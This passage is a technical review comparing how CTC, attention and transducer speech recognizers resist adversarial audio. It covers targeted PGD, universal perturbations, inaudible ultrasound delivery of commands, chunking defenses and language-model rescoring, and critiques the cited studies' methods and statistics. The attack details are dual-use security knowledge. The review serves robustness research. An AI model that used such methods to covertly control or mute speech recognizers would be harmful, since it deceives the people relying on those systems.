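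Noise training had a much smaller effect than the choice of model. It made the two recurrent models 3 to 4 dB harder to attack and left the other two almost unchanged. The recurrent models also gained the most on ordinary noisy speech. For the one with 5,000 tokens, background noise added 11.4 percentage points to the WER after clean training and 3.0 points after noise training. For the Transformer, it added about 10 points either way. Noise training may have failed to protect the Transformer from attacks because it didn't make the model better at handling noise.

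One result suggests that even these differences may partly be chance. Attacks on the wav2vec 2.0 model trained only with varied speeds needed noise 6 dB louder than attacks on the clean-trained version, and took more than twice as many steps to first succeed. Adding background noise and echoes to the training removed this benefit entirely, for no obvious reason. Pizzi and colleagues report only one trained model for each combination, so the 6 dB could come from random variation between training runs rather than from the varied speeds.

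The demonstration page *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* shows how attacks on a noise-trained recurrent model fail. In one example, the speaker says "but you know more about that than I do sir", and the attacker wants "yes my dear Watson I have solved the mystery". The model outputs "yes my dear child I am afraid of the elements". In the other two published examples, the output also begins as the attacker wants and then continues with different, mostly fluent text. On Whisper, the first token was the main obstacle. On this model, the adversarial noise suppressed the original speech and forced the opening words, but it was too weak to stop the decoder from continuing with more likely words.

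## Matched encoders with different outputs

Olivier and Raj had already compared two outputs on one encoder by removing the attention decoder from a joint CTC/attention model. An attacker could then control the remaining CTC output with noise 3 to 9 dB quieter than the joint model required. In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) instead fixed the attacker's noise limit and number of steps, and measured how much of the target sentence each kind of output produced. The attention decoder was again harder to control, but how much harder depended on how long the attack ran.

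### One Conformer with a choice of outputs

Das and Chau started from a publicly available joint CTC/attention model. Its encoder is a Conformer, a Transformer with added convolutional layers, and both outputs use the same vocabulary of 5,000 word pieces. They fine-tuned copies of the model on about 260,000 Common Voice recordings by speakers with US and Indian accents. Each copy had a different weight w in the training loss:

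loss = w · CTC loss + (1 − w) · attention loss

A weight of 1 trains only the CTC output, and a weight of 0 trains only the attention decoder. For joint training, Das and Chau used weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They tested each jointly trained model with the attention decoder alone and with both outputs combined, using the same weight as in training.

They ran targeted PGD on about 1,000 recordings, with greedy decoding and no language model. The attack minimized the same weighted loss for the attacker's sentence, with w set to the weight used in decoding, so it used the CTC output only when the recognizer did. They capped the square root of the sum of the noise's squared samples at 2.0. For a five-second recording with samples between −1 and 1, this allows a typical noise amplitude of about 0.7% of the maximum. The noise could reach the cap within 40 steps, so most of the attack reshaped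 the noise rather than making it louder.

The table gives the target WER.

| CTC weight in training | Output used in decoding | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | CTC | 37.53% | 15.19% | 8.99% | 7.14% |
| 0.3 | Both | 59.87% | 35.21% | 23.94% | 19.22% |
| 0.5 | Both | 61.55% | 37.49% | 26.09% | 20.40% |
| 0.7 | Both | 76.64% | 53.91% | 42.44% | 36.99% |
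| 0.0 | Attention | 93.35% | 72.31% | 57.57% | 49.79% |
| 0.3 | Attention | 96.80% | 79.36% | 67.16% | 60.15% |
| 0.5 | Attention | 99.95% | 81.29% | 68.45% | 63.29% |
| 0.7 | Attention | 97.06% | 82.45% | 69.57% | 60.56% |

The CTC model was the easiest to control at every stage, although the ranking reverses for universal perturbations. Its word error rate on clean speech was also higher, at 20.85% compared with 16.62% for the attention model.

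The choice of target sentences probably widened the gap. Das and Chau wanted targets that shared few words with the original sentences, so they generated "lorem ipsum", a mock Latin filler text. Mock Latin conflicts at almost every step with the English word patterns that an attention decoder has learned, whereas a CTC output applies no such patterns after the encoder. The attention decoder might have been considerably easier to attack with an English command as the target, but Das and Chau did not try one.

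The encoders were also not quite identical. All the models started from the same weights, but up to 30 rounds of fine-tuning with different losses changed each encoder differently. The encoder is completely fixed only in the comparison between two ways of decoding the same jointly trained model. There, decoding with both outputs instead of the attention decoder alone lowered the target WER after 2,000 steps by 24 to 43 percentage points.

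### The gap depends on the number of steps

None of the attacks had levelled off by 2,000 steps. Over the last 500 steps, the target WER fell by 7.8 points for the attention model and 1.9 points for the CTC model. The gap between them narrowed from 57 points after 1,000 steps to 43 after 2,000. If the attacks had stopped at 500 steps, the attention model would have looked almost immune to control, with a target WER of 93.35%.

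The figures therefore measure how much an attacker achieves with a given amount of computation. The attack brought the CTC model to 37.53% in 500 steps but had not brought the attention model that far in 2,000, so the attention model would need more than four times as many steps to reach that level. The figures are little guide to how far the attack would get with more steps. Attacks with up to 5,000 steps had already produced every target sentence on Lingvo and on Olivier and Raj's Transformer with an attention decoder, although under different noise limits.

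Training models with CTC and then dropping it also mainly slowed the attack. After 2,000 steps, the attack on these models had reached about the same target WER as the attack on the attention-only model after 1,300 to 1,400 steps.

Das and Chau expected such a benefit because Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) had found, in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, that image models trained on several tasks became harder to attack on each one. Das and Chau therefore also trained some models to classify the speaker's accent. Their most robust model was trained on all three tasks and used only the attention decoder for recognition. Its target WER was 67.04% after 2,000 steps.

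The results for accent training alone are a reason for caution about small differences. As Das and Chau raised the weight of this task from 10% to 50%, the target WER after 2,000 steps was 47.28%, 51.23%, 57.75%, 55.61% and 50.43%, compared with 49.79% without it. Each figure comes from one trained model, so some of this variation may be chance. The 43-point gap between the CTC and attention models is much larger than these fluctuations, but the advantage of 10 to 13 points from training with CTC is not.

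### Does CTC dominate the joint score?

Das and Chau concluded that an attacker can use the CTC output to take over the joint prediction. *Decoupled Structure for Improved Adaptability of End-to-End Models* (2023) gives the usual scoring rule for joint decoding:

score = w · log P(CTC) + (1 − w) · log P(attention)

For an unfinished sentence, the CTC part is a prefix score, which sums over the frames at which the partial text could end. Suppose an attacker has raised the target's CTC score to 50 above the original sentence's, while the attention decoder still scores the original 20 higher. With w at 0.3, the target leads by 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 20 = 1, so the CTC score determines the outcome despite its smaller weight.

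With w at 0.7, the same target would lead by 29, so if CTC domination were the whole explanation, the attack should become easier as the CTC weight rises. Instead, it became harder between weights of 0.3 and 0.7, where the target WER after 2,000 steps rose from 19.22% to 36.99%. The WER then dropped to 7.14% for CTC alone. Das and Chau point out that a CTC output with less training and a lower weight could still overpower the decoder. This might explain why the attack worked better at 0.3 than at 0.7, but if more CTC training made the output more robust, the model trained only with CTC should have been the hardest to attack. The experiment also changed the weight in training and decoding together, so it can't separate the two effects.

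The search method can limit how much one output dominates the result. *Joint Beam Search Integrating CTC, Attention, and Transducer Decoders* (2024) describes an attention-driven search in which the attention decoder proposes the candidates and the other outputs only add to their scores. A target that the attention decoder never proposes cannot win, however high its CTC score.

The CTC loss may also help the attacker find the noise. *Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition using Multi-task Learning* (2016) proposed joint training because attention alone can be too flexible to find a proper alignment, and adding CTC made training converge faster. CTC could speed up an attack in the same way, by showing which frames should produce which parts of the target. This could be tested by computing the noise with the joint loss and then decoding with attention alone. If the target still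 appeared, CTC would be helping mainly through its gradient. Otherwise, the attack must have depended on the CTC score in decoding.

Das and Chau's attack on the models that dropped CTC used only the attention loss. A white-box attacker could also guide the attack with the unused CTC output or, if the defender deleted that output, train a new one on top of the encoder. The 60% to 63% may therefore overstate how much protection this kind of training gives.

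### Peaky outputs

Das and Chau suspected that CTC is easy to attack because its outputs are sharply peaked. A trained CTC model typically gives the blank a probability near one in most frames, and each token appears as a brief spike. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, traced this to the way CTC counts alignments. A one-token text has 5,050 possible alignments with a 100-frame recording, and on average the blank fills 66% of their frames. At the start of training all symbols are about equally probable, so the loss raises the probability of the most frequent one, the blank. Alignments with many blanks then gain weight, which raises the blank's probability further.

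Spikes could make an attack easier, because the attacker has to suppress or create a token in only a few frames. Carlini and Wagner found that silencing DeepSpeech took much quieter noise than making it output a sentence, which fits this idea, at least for suppression. But a confident blank prediction could also make new tokens harder to create. Das and Chau did not measure how peaked their models' outputs were.

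Like CTC models, transducers produce highly peaked, overconfident distributions (*Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition*, 2023), so they should share any weakness that peaks cause. A more direct test would be to attack two CTC models that differ only in how peaked their outputs are. *CR-CTC* (2024) describes two suitable training methods. One trains the model to give consistent outputs for two altered versions of the same recording, which also suppresses the peaks. The other adds a loss that rewards smoother distributions.

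### Changing the decoding weights under a weaker attack

In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) changed the decoding weight of a joint model with a recurrent encoder, without retraining it. They used recordings of talks. Their untargeted, single-step attack altered the log-mel features instead of the audio, and they computed the test noise against the attention decoder alone.

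Giving CTC half the weight in decoding lowered the word error rate from 22.8% to 18.6% on the unaltered recordings and from 78.8% to 68.3% with loud white noise. Under the adversarial noise, the rate stayed at about 90%, even though the attack did not use the CTC output. The adversarial noise had presumably damaged the encoder's vectors, which both outputs use.

An error rate this high leaves little room for a difference to appear. Kürzinger and colleagues also trained a model partly on adversarial examples. Under the same kind of attack, its error rate was 63.3% with attention alone and 56.8% with CTC included. CTC may therefore help against noise that an attacker computed without CTC. Das and Chau found the reverse when the attack included the CTC loss and targeted a particular sentence.

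When Kürzinger and colleagues combined the two attacks on single sentences, the combination did less damage than either attack alone. On the Peter Piper tongue twister, the character error rate was 54.3% with noise aimed at the attention decoder, 41.3% with noise aimed at CTC, and 34.8% with an equal mix. The method adds two noises that each have a fixed size in every feature, so they cancel wherever their signs differ. The mix therefore contained less noise, so its weaker effect doesn't show that a joint model is harder to attack.

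Sharing an encoder probably matters more for such transfer than sharing an output type. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), untargeted noise computed for one CTC model raised the word error rate of another from 2% to as much as 19%, but barely affected Whisper. The paper presents this as a boundary between CTC models and attention encoder-decoders, but Whisper also differs from the CTC models in its encoder and training data. When Olivier and Raj kept the encoder the same, noise computed for the CTC output severely disrupted the attention decoder.

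The ordinary word error rate can also be misleading when the decoders differ. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that untargeted attacks on Whisper mostly cause insertions, because the decoder repeats itself or produces unrelated fluent text, while errors in CTC models stay close to the damaged audio. One corrupted passage can therefore add many more errors to Whisper's total than to a CTC model's.

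### Lattice-free MMI against CTC

*Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR* (Shao, Villalba and colleagues, 2022) compared two training losses on Conformers of the same design. One model used CTC and the other used lattice-free maximum mutual information (LF-MMI), which comes from hybrid systems. Both had 12 layers and took the same log-mel features as input.

Povey, Peddinti and colleagues (2016), in *Purely sequence-trained neural networks for ASR based on lattice-free MMI*, developed this loss for Kaldi. It compares the paths that spell the correct text with all the paths through a graph of possible phone sequences:

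LF-MMI loss = −log (summed scores of the correct text's paths / summed scores of all paths)

CTC also sums over the correct text's paths, but its symbol probabilities add up to one in every frame, so it needs no denominator. LF-MMI normalizes only over the whole sequence, and its denominator includes a simple language model over phones, so the network learns to tell the correct text apart from plausible alternatives.

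Shao and colleagues ran targeted PGD with 500 steps. The LF-MMI model seemed more robust under both noise limits, but Joshi and colleagues, at the same laboratory, had attacked what appears to be the same LF-MMI model with larger steps and got very different results:

| Noise limit | CTC, steps of 0.3% of the limit | LF-MMI, steps of 0.3% of the limit | LF-MMI, steps of 20% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
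| 0.01 | 70.83% | 87.04% | 40.71% |
| 0.1 | 18.98% | 42.13% | 16.47% |

With the larger steps, the target WER for LF-MMI was lower than Shao and colleagues had measured for CTC. Their steps were so small that a sample needed 334 of them in the same direction to reach the limit. In their printed example, with a limit of 0.01, the noise had an SNR of 35.93 dB after 500 steps and 22.76 dB after seven larger ones, so the longer attack left much of the allowed noise unused. Larger steps might also have strengthened the attack on CTC, but nobody reports testing this.

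The amount of data is another problem. Shao and colleagues describe a test on 100 recordings, but every target WER they print is a whole multiple of 1/216. The figures therefore seem to cover only 216 target words, or about 15 sentences as long as their printed example. On that count, 42.13% and 18.98% are 91 and 41 wrong words, a difference that a few sentences could produce. Joshi and colleagues also used 100 recordings, and their figures may cover all of them, which would make the comparison of step sizes less exact.

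Besides their losses, the two models differed in how much audio they could use during training. The LF-MMI model learned from complete recordings, while the CTC model was a streaming recognizer, built to transcribe speech as it arrives. At each point in a recording, the CTC model could use all the earlier audio but only a limited, randomly chosen amount of later audio. The documentation for icefall, the toolkit behind this model, describes how a mask on the Conformer's attention layers sets such limits. This training may have changed how the encoder spreads information across frames.

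Zhang, Manohar and colleagues (2021), in *On Lattice-Free Boosted MMI Training*, treat the loss, the alignment rules and the output units as separate choices. A model trained with the MMI loss can use CTC's blank or hidden Markov states, for example, and its units can be characters or word pieces. Shao and colleagues don't report which alignment rules or units they used, so their models may also have differed in these. Their experiment therefore compares two complete training recipes on the same network design. A future experiment could change only the loss by following Zhang and colleagues, who trained models under both losses with the same CTC alignment rules and word pieces.

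### Cutting the audio into chunks

Shao and colleagues ran these attacks mainly to test a defense that requires no retraining. In this defense, the recognizer divides the recording into chunks, runs the encoder on each one separately, and joins the outputs before decoding. An attacker who computed the noise on the whole recording may have relied on sounds in one place to change a word in another, and chunking breaks these connections.

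It protected the LF-MMI model but considerably reduced its accuracy. With two-second chunks, the target WER at the 0.1 limit rose from 42.13% to 86.57%, but the error rate on clean speech also rose, from 4.89% to 28.89%. The streaming model performed better because it had been trained to work with limited later audio. For this model, the chunk size limits how much later audio the encoder can use, but the encoder can still use earlier audio. The table shows the results at the 0.1 limit.

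| Look-ahead | Clean WER | Target WER, attack on the whole recording | Target WER, attack with matching chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 2.67% | 18.98% | not applicable |
| 2 seconds | 4.44% | 37.50% | 13.43% |
| 0.64 seconds | 4.44% | 50.93% | 17.59% |
| 0.32 seconds | 5.33% | 55.56% | 20.83% |
| 0.16 seconds | 7.56% | 61.11% | 20.37% |

The last column shows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes the noise with the same chunk size as the defender. This restored almost all of the attack's success. Shao and colleagues conclude that chunking still offers some protection, because an attacker who adapts to small chunks has less of the recording to work with when changing each word. They point out that the average target WER across the four defense sizes rose as the attacker's chunks got smaller. But an attacker doesn't have to use small chunks. Noise computed with two-second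 chunks had an average target WER of only 24.77% across the four sizes, so it worked fairly well even when the defender's chunks were shorter.

Shao and colleagues also suggest choosing the chunks at random for each recording. An attacker could respond by averaging the gradient over many random choices of chunks, as Olivier and Raj did for random noise, but Shao and colleagues did not test this.

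Reducing the look-ahead from the whole recording to 0.16 seconds raised the target WER from 18.98% to 20.37%, which is three more wrong words out of 216. If attacks depended heavily on noise later in the recording, a short look-ahead should have protected the model more than this, even when the attacker knew about it.

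## Attention, transducer and CTC models under one universal perturbation

Das and Chau found the CTC output the easiest to control when the attacker computed new noise for every recording. Lu and colleagues found a CTC model the hardest to control with a universal perturbation, a single sound that has to work on any recording. They placed a four-second sound before the speech to make three models output "thank you" whatever the speaker said. This worked on 99.92% of test recordings for an attention model, 35.65% for a transducer and 0% for the CTC model.

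### One sound for every recording

A universal attack replaces the loss on one recording with a sum over a whole training set D:

minimize Σ ℓ(T(δ, x), y) over all x in D, subject to max|δ| < ε

Here T combines the sound δ with a recording x, and y is the fixed target. Lu and colleagues either added the sound over the first four seconds of the speech or prepended it to the unaltered speech. They optimized each sound on the 281,241 training recordings of LibriSpeech and tested it on 2,620 new recordings from the test-clean set and 2,939 from the harder test-other set.

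Optimizing over many recordings was essential. Lu and colleagues also computed a separate noise for the attention model on each of five recordings, with an empty transcript as the target. On average, each noise produced an empty transcript for only 0.7% of the test-clean recordings.

All three models had the same encoder design, a small Conformer with 16 layers, and the same vocabulary of 1,000 word pieces. The transducer added a prediction network with one recurrent layer. The attention model added the same type of recurrent decoder plus an attention mechanism, and the CTC model added only a single output layer. Lu and colleagues trained each model separately, so the encoders did not share weights.

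They did not try to hide the sound from listeners. The limit ε was 32,768, the full range of a 16-bit recording. This is about twice the peak of a typical test-clean recording, or a relative peak level of +6 dB. The table shows the results on test-clean; those on test-other were similar.

| Target | Model | Added: success rate | Added: relative peak level | Prepended: success rate | Prepended: relative peak level |
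|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript | Attention | 99.35% | −7.69 dB | 99.54% | −30.86 dB |
| Empty transcript | Transducer | 14.66% | +6.00 dB | 41.18% | −3.51 dB |
| Empty transcript | CTC | 3.28% | +6.00 dB | 1.26% | −4.72 dB |
| "thank you" | Attention | 98.74% | −0.55 dB | 99.92% | −23.52 dB |
| "thank you" | Transducer | 1.85% | +6.00 dB | 35.65% | −0.24 dB |
| "thank you" | CTC | 0% | +6.00 dB | 0% | −0.27 dB |

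The attention model was easier to attack, since attacks succeeded more often and with quieter sounds. Even so, most of these sounds were far louder than the noise in attacks on single recordings. The "thank you" sound added for the attention model peaked at almost the same level as the speech.

The added sounds for the transducer and the CTC model reached the loudness limit. The prepended sounds for these models peaked at only 29% to 49% of it, so the limit did not cause those attacks to fail. Lower limits did weaken the prepended attack on the transducer. With the empty transcript as the target, the success rate fell from 41.18% to 28.63% at a limit of 4,000 and to 3.32% at 2,000. The sound at the lowest limit was still about 13 dB louder than the one that made the attention model output an empty transcript almost every time.

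### How the attention model skips the speech

The empty transcript, written ∅ below, makes the difference between the designs easy to see. Its probability under each one is

attention: P(∅|x) = P(end|x)

CTC: P(∅|x) = P(blank|h₁) × … × P(blank|hₙ)

transducer: P(∅|x) = P(blank|h₁, start) × … × P(blank|hₙ, start)

where "end" is the end-of-sentence token and "start" is the state of the prediction network before the model has emitted any token. To silence an attention model, the attacker has to change one decision, the first token. To silence a CTC model or a transducer, the attacker has to make the blank win in every frame, including frames of clean speech that the sound doesn't overlap.

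The success rate makes this even harder, because an attack counts as a failure if a single word survives. Suppose a sound suppresses each word of a 20-word sentence with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The transcript is then empty only 12% of the time, although the sound removes 90% of the words on average. Lu and colleagues report no target WER for these attacks, so partial control of the transducer or the CTC model would not show up in their results.

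In the attention map for one altered recording, the decoder's attention stayed on the opening, and the decoder stopped early. A single map can't show how often this happens, but the attack succeeded on nearly every recording, and many contained several seconds of clean speech that the model must have ignored.

This attention model was also fragile without an attack. When Lu and colleagues placed four seconds of silence before each test-clean recording, its word error rate rose from 4.9% to 11.9%, while the transducer's rose from 2.6% to 4.5% and the CTC model's stayed at 3.6%. The three models rank in the same order of vulnerability under attack. The attention model may have learned to expect speech near the start of a recording. If so, training it on recordings that open with long silences might remove part of the weakness, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

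Larger attention models can fail in a similar way. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a universal 0.64-second sound that an attacker can play before any speech to stop Whisper from transcribing it. The sound also works on other types of recordings and other speech tasks. Muting is the same objective as the empty-transcript target in the 2021 experiment, although *Muting Whisper* presents it as new.

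Forcing a longer sentence on the attention model was much harder. The prepended attack succeeded on 95.69% of test-clean recordings with a misspelled "carpe diem" as the target and on 66.87% with "to be or not to be". When Lu and colleagues extended the quotation with "that is the question", the success rate dropped to 1.57%. A 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never worked, but it is also too long to say in four seconds at a normal pace. Speaking time matters because the optimized sounds contained noises resembling the target phrase. The attack seems to work partly by pronouncing the target and partly by making the decoder stop afterwards.

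### The transducer's decoder state

The transducer was nearly as hard to control as the CTC model under the added sounds. Since the transducer also has a recurrent decoder, this suggests that the attention model's main weakness is its ability to skip frames. But under the prepended sounds, the transducer was much easier to control than the CTC model.

To explain this, Lu and colleagues compared recordings of different lengths, using the empty transcript as the target. The success rate of the sound added over the speech fell sharply for recordings longer than four seconds, which it didn't fully cover. The prepended sound worked about equally well at every length. They suggest that the prepended sound puts the decoder into a bad recurrent state before the speech begins, so that the alignment fails regardless of the speech's length.

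This explanation doesn't fit the empty transcript. The prediction network is the only recurrent part of the transducer's decoder, and it receives only the tokens already emitted. If the model has emitted no tokens before the speech begins, the network is still in its start state, as it would be without the sound.

The start state could still cause errors later. Once the sound has suppressed the first few words, the transducer has to process speech from the middle of a sentence with a decoder state that belongs to the beginning. This combination is rare in training, so the transducer might output blanks. But a successful added sound creates the same mismatch after four seconds, and in those cases the transducer usually still transcribed some of the remaining speech.

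The encoder is a more likely source of the difference. It receives a prepended sound in the same form every time, whereas an added sound is mixed with different speech in each recording. The constant input may affect later frames more reliably through the Conformer's attention layers. When the target is "thank you", the decoder state does change, so the explanation by Lu and colleagues could apply. But the success rate was slightly lower than for the empty transcript, so the attack doesn't seem to require that change.

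### Independent outputs and the CTC model

Lu and colleagues attribute the CTC model's resistance to its independent outputs. The empty transcript can test this explanation. The formulas above give its probability in both the CTC model and the transducer as a product of one blank probability per frame, and neither model has any emitted tokens to condition on. If independence were the whole explanation, the two models should resist about equally well, but the prepended sound silenced the transducer on 41.18% of recordings and the CTC model on 1.26%. The different training losses may have produced encoders that differ in how much they carry the sound's effect to later frames. The transducer may also combine its constant start state with the audio in a way that favors the blank. Chance could also have played a part, since the experiment had only one trained model of each type.

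Separately trained encoders can differ considerably even when their design and loss are the same. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) describes five CTC models that differed only in their random seeds. Their Conformer encoders were as wide as those in the 2021 experiment but half as deep. The attacker computed noise for each recording, at an SNR of 30 dB, to make the model output the word "But" before the original sentence. The noise worked on 96% to 100% of recordings against the model it was computed for, but on only 11% to 28% against the other four.

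The high success rates also show that a small Conformer with a CTC output is not generally resistant to targeted noise. That task was easier than forcing "thank you", because the attacker did not have to change the rest of the transcript. The universal attack would count as a failure if a CTC model output "thank you" followed by the speaker's own words. The 0% success rate therefore doesn't show whether the sound failed to produce the target words or failed to remove the others.

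The length of the sound also makes frame-by-frame models harder to attack. Recordings in test-clean last 7.4 seconds on average, so a four-second sound added to the speech can cover at most 54% of a recording of average length. A prepended sound covers none of it. An attention decoder can stop early and leave the uncovered part untranscribed, but a successful attack on a CTC model or a transducer has to suppress every word there, even though the sound doesn't overlap those words. A sound that repeats or lasts as long as the speech would make more sense against these models. Lu and colleagues tested only four-second sounds and filled the rest with zeros. They also used each model's standard loss to keep the attack simple and uniform, although they note that losses could be designed for a particular architecture.

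### The order reverses without a target

Lu and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack on the same models, using a method from *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019). It computes one sound that raises the loss on the correct transcripts as far as possible. The order of the models reversed:

| Model | WER on test-clean | WER on test-other |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 76.0% | 100.5% |
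| Transducer | 87.5% | 100.6% |
| CTC | 106.1% | 121.2% |

Part of the reversal may come from how word error rate counts mistakes. A model that outputs nothing has a word error rate of 100%, so a decoder that stops early can't do worse unless it also inserts words. The CTC model's rate exceeded 100%, so it inserted more words than it got right.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a CTC model still transcribes clean frames correctly. If the model had transcribed everything after the four-second sound correctly, it would have needed almost two errors for every word under the sound to reach an error rate of 106.1%. Many insertions could produce that rate, but it is easier to explain if the sound also disrupted the transcription of later frames. Lu and colleagues do not report where in the recordings the errors occurred.

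### Universal sounds that control CTC and hybrid systems

Other researchers have since produced targeted universal perturbations against CTC models. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes one such attack on DeepSpeech by Zong and colleagues (2021). Without a penalty on loudness, their perturbations succeeded about 99% of the time on five commands. When they penalized the peak of the sound, the average success rate fell to 54.21%.

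This contradicts Lu and colleagues' conclusion that targeted universal attacks do not exist for CTC models. Both experiments allowed very loud sounds, so a stricter loudness limit can't explain the 0%. DeepSpeech and the Conformer have different encoders, and the attacks also differed in their targets and optimization. No one has run both attacks on the same CTC model to find out which of these differences matters.

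Two later attacks also handle speech that the perturbation does not cover. In *Human-in-the-Loop Adversarial Audio Spectrogram Patch Attack on Speech Recognition*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a sound shorter than a second to deliver a command to a CTC model. They point out that such a short sound does not affect later frames, so the model would still transcribe whatever the user says next. Their attack adds brief noises at regular intervals to mute this remaining speech. They report a success rate of 100%, while Sun and colleagues put it above 90% for ten commands.

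Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, used longer sounds instead. They transmit the sound by ultrasound, which people can't hear, so it doesn't have to be short or quiet. Imperfections in the microphone convert it back into ordinary audio frequencies. They optimized their perturbations with the CTC loss and varied the timing, loudness and echo of the user's speech. One sound muted up to 27,531 utterances not used in the optimization, and another changed 18,956 to the attacker's command. These are counts, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages for DeepSpeech.

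The same approach works on a hybrid system. Sun and colleagues attacked a Kaldi model with two sounds played together. They first optimized one to make the recognizer treat any speech as noise, then the other to produce the command. They cut the test recordings into 2.5-second clips so that the combined sound could cover all of the speech. The success rate averaged 64.6% over ten commands and was highest, at 84%, for "take a picture". The average SNR was about 0 dB, meaning the sound had about as much energy as the speech.

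These attacks suggest that the low success rates on frame-by-frame models in the 2021 experiment had much to do with the attack's design. Frame-by-frame models still showed a real advantage over attention models when the sound was prepended, because an attacker could silence the attention model with a fairly quiet sound before the speech. That advantage applies to short sounds that leave most of the speech clean, and it is no reason to expect a CTC model to resist noise that covers the full recording.

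### How much evidence there is on transducers

No targeted attack published from 2022 to 2026 appears to optimize noise for each recording against a transducer. Olivier and Raj's comparison of seven models did not include a transducer. The closest evidence is in *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which reports untargeted attacks on many recognizers, including two 1.1-billion-parameter versions of Nvidia's Parakeet, one a transducer and the other a CTC model.

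Shah and colleagues used PGD to compute noise for each recording and also computed universal noise for each model. They averaged the results over several sets of recordings and noise limits from 10 to 40 dB SNR. The table shows how many percentage points each attack added to the word error rate on English speech.

| Model | Output | Noise for each recording | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet 1.1B | Transducer | 69.1 | 10.9 |
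| Parakeet 1.1B | CTC | 71.2 | 8.4 |
| Canary 1B | Attention | 61.7 | 14.8 |
| Whisper large | Attention | 53.6 | 6.2 |

The two Parakeet models were about equally easy to disrupt. The CTC version did slightly worse when the noise was specific to each recording and slightly better when it was universal. With only one trained model of each design, differences of two or three points are too small to rank the designs. The results for individual datasets don't include the attacks on either Parakeet model.

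Under the universal perturbation, the CTC version of Parakeet falls between two attention models, Whisper and Canary, whereas the CTC model did worst in Lu and colleagues' untargeted test. The noise was also much weaker than in that 2021 experiment, and the attention models differ from Parakeet in their training data. Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models generally resist adversarial attacks better than attention models. But most of the CTC models they attacked were versions of wav2vec 2.0 or similar models that first learn from unlabelled speech, so the advantage may come from that training.

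None of these figures measures how easily an attacker could make a transducer output chosen words with noise made for one recording. Testing this should be feasible, because Lu and colleagues already optimized sounds through the transducer loss. Running the same optimization on one recording at a time, with noise that covers all the speech, would remove the disadvantage of the four-second sound.

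## Adding a language model or self-supervised pretraining

Many recognizers use an external language model trained only on text in practice, but most comparisons of CTC models, attention encoder-decoders and transducers leave it out. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj added a language model to each of nine recognizers, and targeted noise worked better on all nine, even though a language model lowers the score of implausible sentences and might be expected to make attacks harder. They also found that noise made for two recognizers could make others output much of the target sentence, as long as all of them had been pretrained on unlabelled speech.

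### Language models during and after the search

*Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, distinguishes shallow fusion, which applies the language model to partial sentences during beam search, from rescoring, which happens after the search is finished. In rescoring, the recognizer returns an N-best list of its top candidates. A second, usually more powerful language model then scores these complete sentences, and the sentence with the best combined score becomes the transcript.

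Fusion and rescoring can eliminate the attacker's sentence at different points. With fusion, as in Kaldi, the search can drop a target with an unlikely opening before later audio supports it. With rescoring, the language model acts only after the search has produced a list of candidates, so it can move a target from third place to first but cannot add one that is missing.

Some systems also let a language model write its own correction. *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?* (2023) tests ChatGPT on choosing a sentence from the N-best list and on writing a new one based on the list. A model that writes a new sentence could produce the attacker's sentence from misspelled versions of it in the list, or it could restore the original.

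Rescoring models can be fragile themselves. *Investigating Training Strategies and Model Robustness of Low-Rank Adaptation for Language Modeling* (2024) reports that similar-sounding errors in the N-best list made rescoring less accurate. Models adapted by training only a small set of weights lost more accuracy than fully fine-tuned ones. But the tests changed the text directly, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve through the audio.

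### How large a lead the target needs

The target y beats a rival r only if its acoustic lead exceeds the rival's language-model lead times the weight γ:

A(y) − A(r) > γ · (log Q(r) − log Q(y))

Here A is the log probability that the recognizer gives a sentence, and Q is the language model's probability. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the rival has a language-model log probability of −22. For a fluent target at −20, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−22 + 20) = −1, so the target can win even if its A is up to 1 lower than the rival's. For a nonsense target at −45, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−22 + 45) = 11.5, so the recognizer must give the nonsense about 99,000 times the rival's probability.

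However, as with Kaldi's word graph, this lead is small when spread over all the frames of a recording. Each additional word also lowers a sentence's language-model probability, which favors short targets over long originals unless the decoder adds a bonus for each word, as many do.

Once the adversarial noise has mostly worked, the strongest competing transcription is more likely to be a misspelled version of the target than the original sentence. The language model then helps the attacker by favoring the correctly spelled target. If it scores the target −20 and the misspelled version −36, the target can still win with an acoustic score up to 8 lower.

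### An n-gram model that helped the attacker

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They took 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each one a target of similar length, such as "he had hardly the strength to stammer". Every target was a sentence from another LibriSpeech recording.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj computed the noise for these transferred attacks on two proxy models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, by minimizing the sum of their CTC losses over 10,000 steps. They kept the noise from the step that worked best on a third model, Data2Vec Base, then tested the same recordings, at an average SNR of 30 dB, on other recognizers. They define success as one minus the target WER, with a minimum of zero, so a sentence that partly matches the target can count as a partial success. The last column of the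 table is the approximate share of wrong target words that the language model corrected.

| Model | Hours of pretraining / fine-tuning | Success without language model | Success with language model | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large (proxy) | 60,000 / 960 | 80.2% | 88.0% | 39% |
| HuBERT Large (proxy) | 60,000 / 960 | 77.3% | 87.2% | 44% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 60,000 / 960 | 63.9% | 80.9% | 47% |
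| Data2Vec Large | 960 / 960 | 56.9% | 66.0% | 21% |
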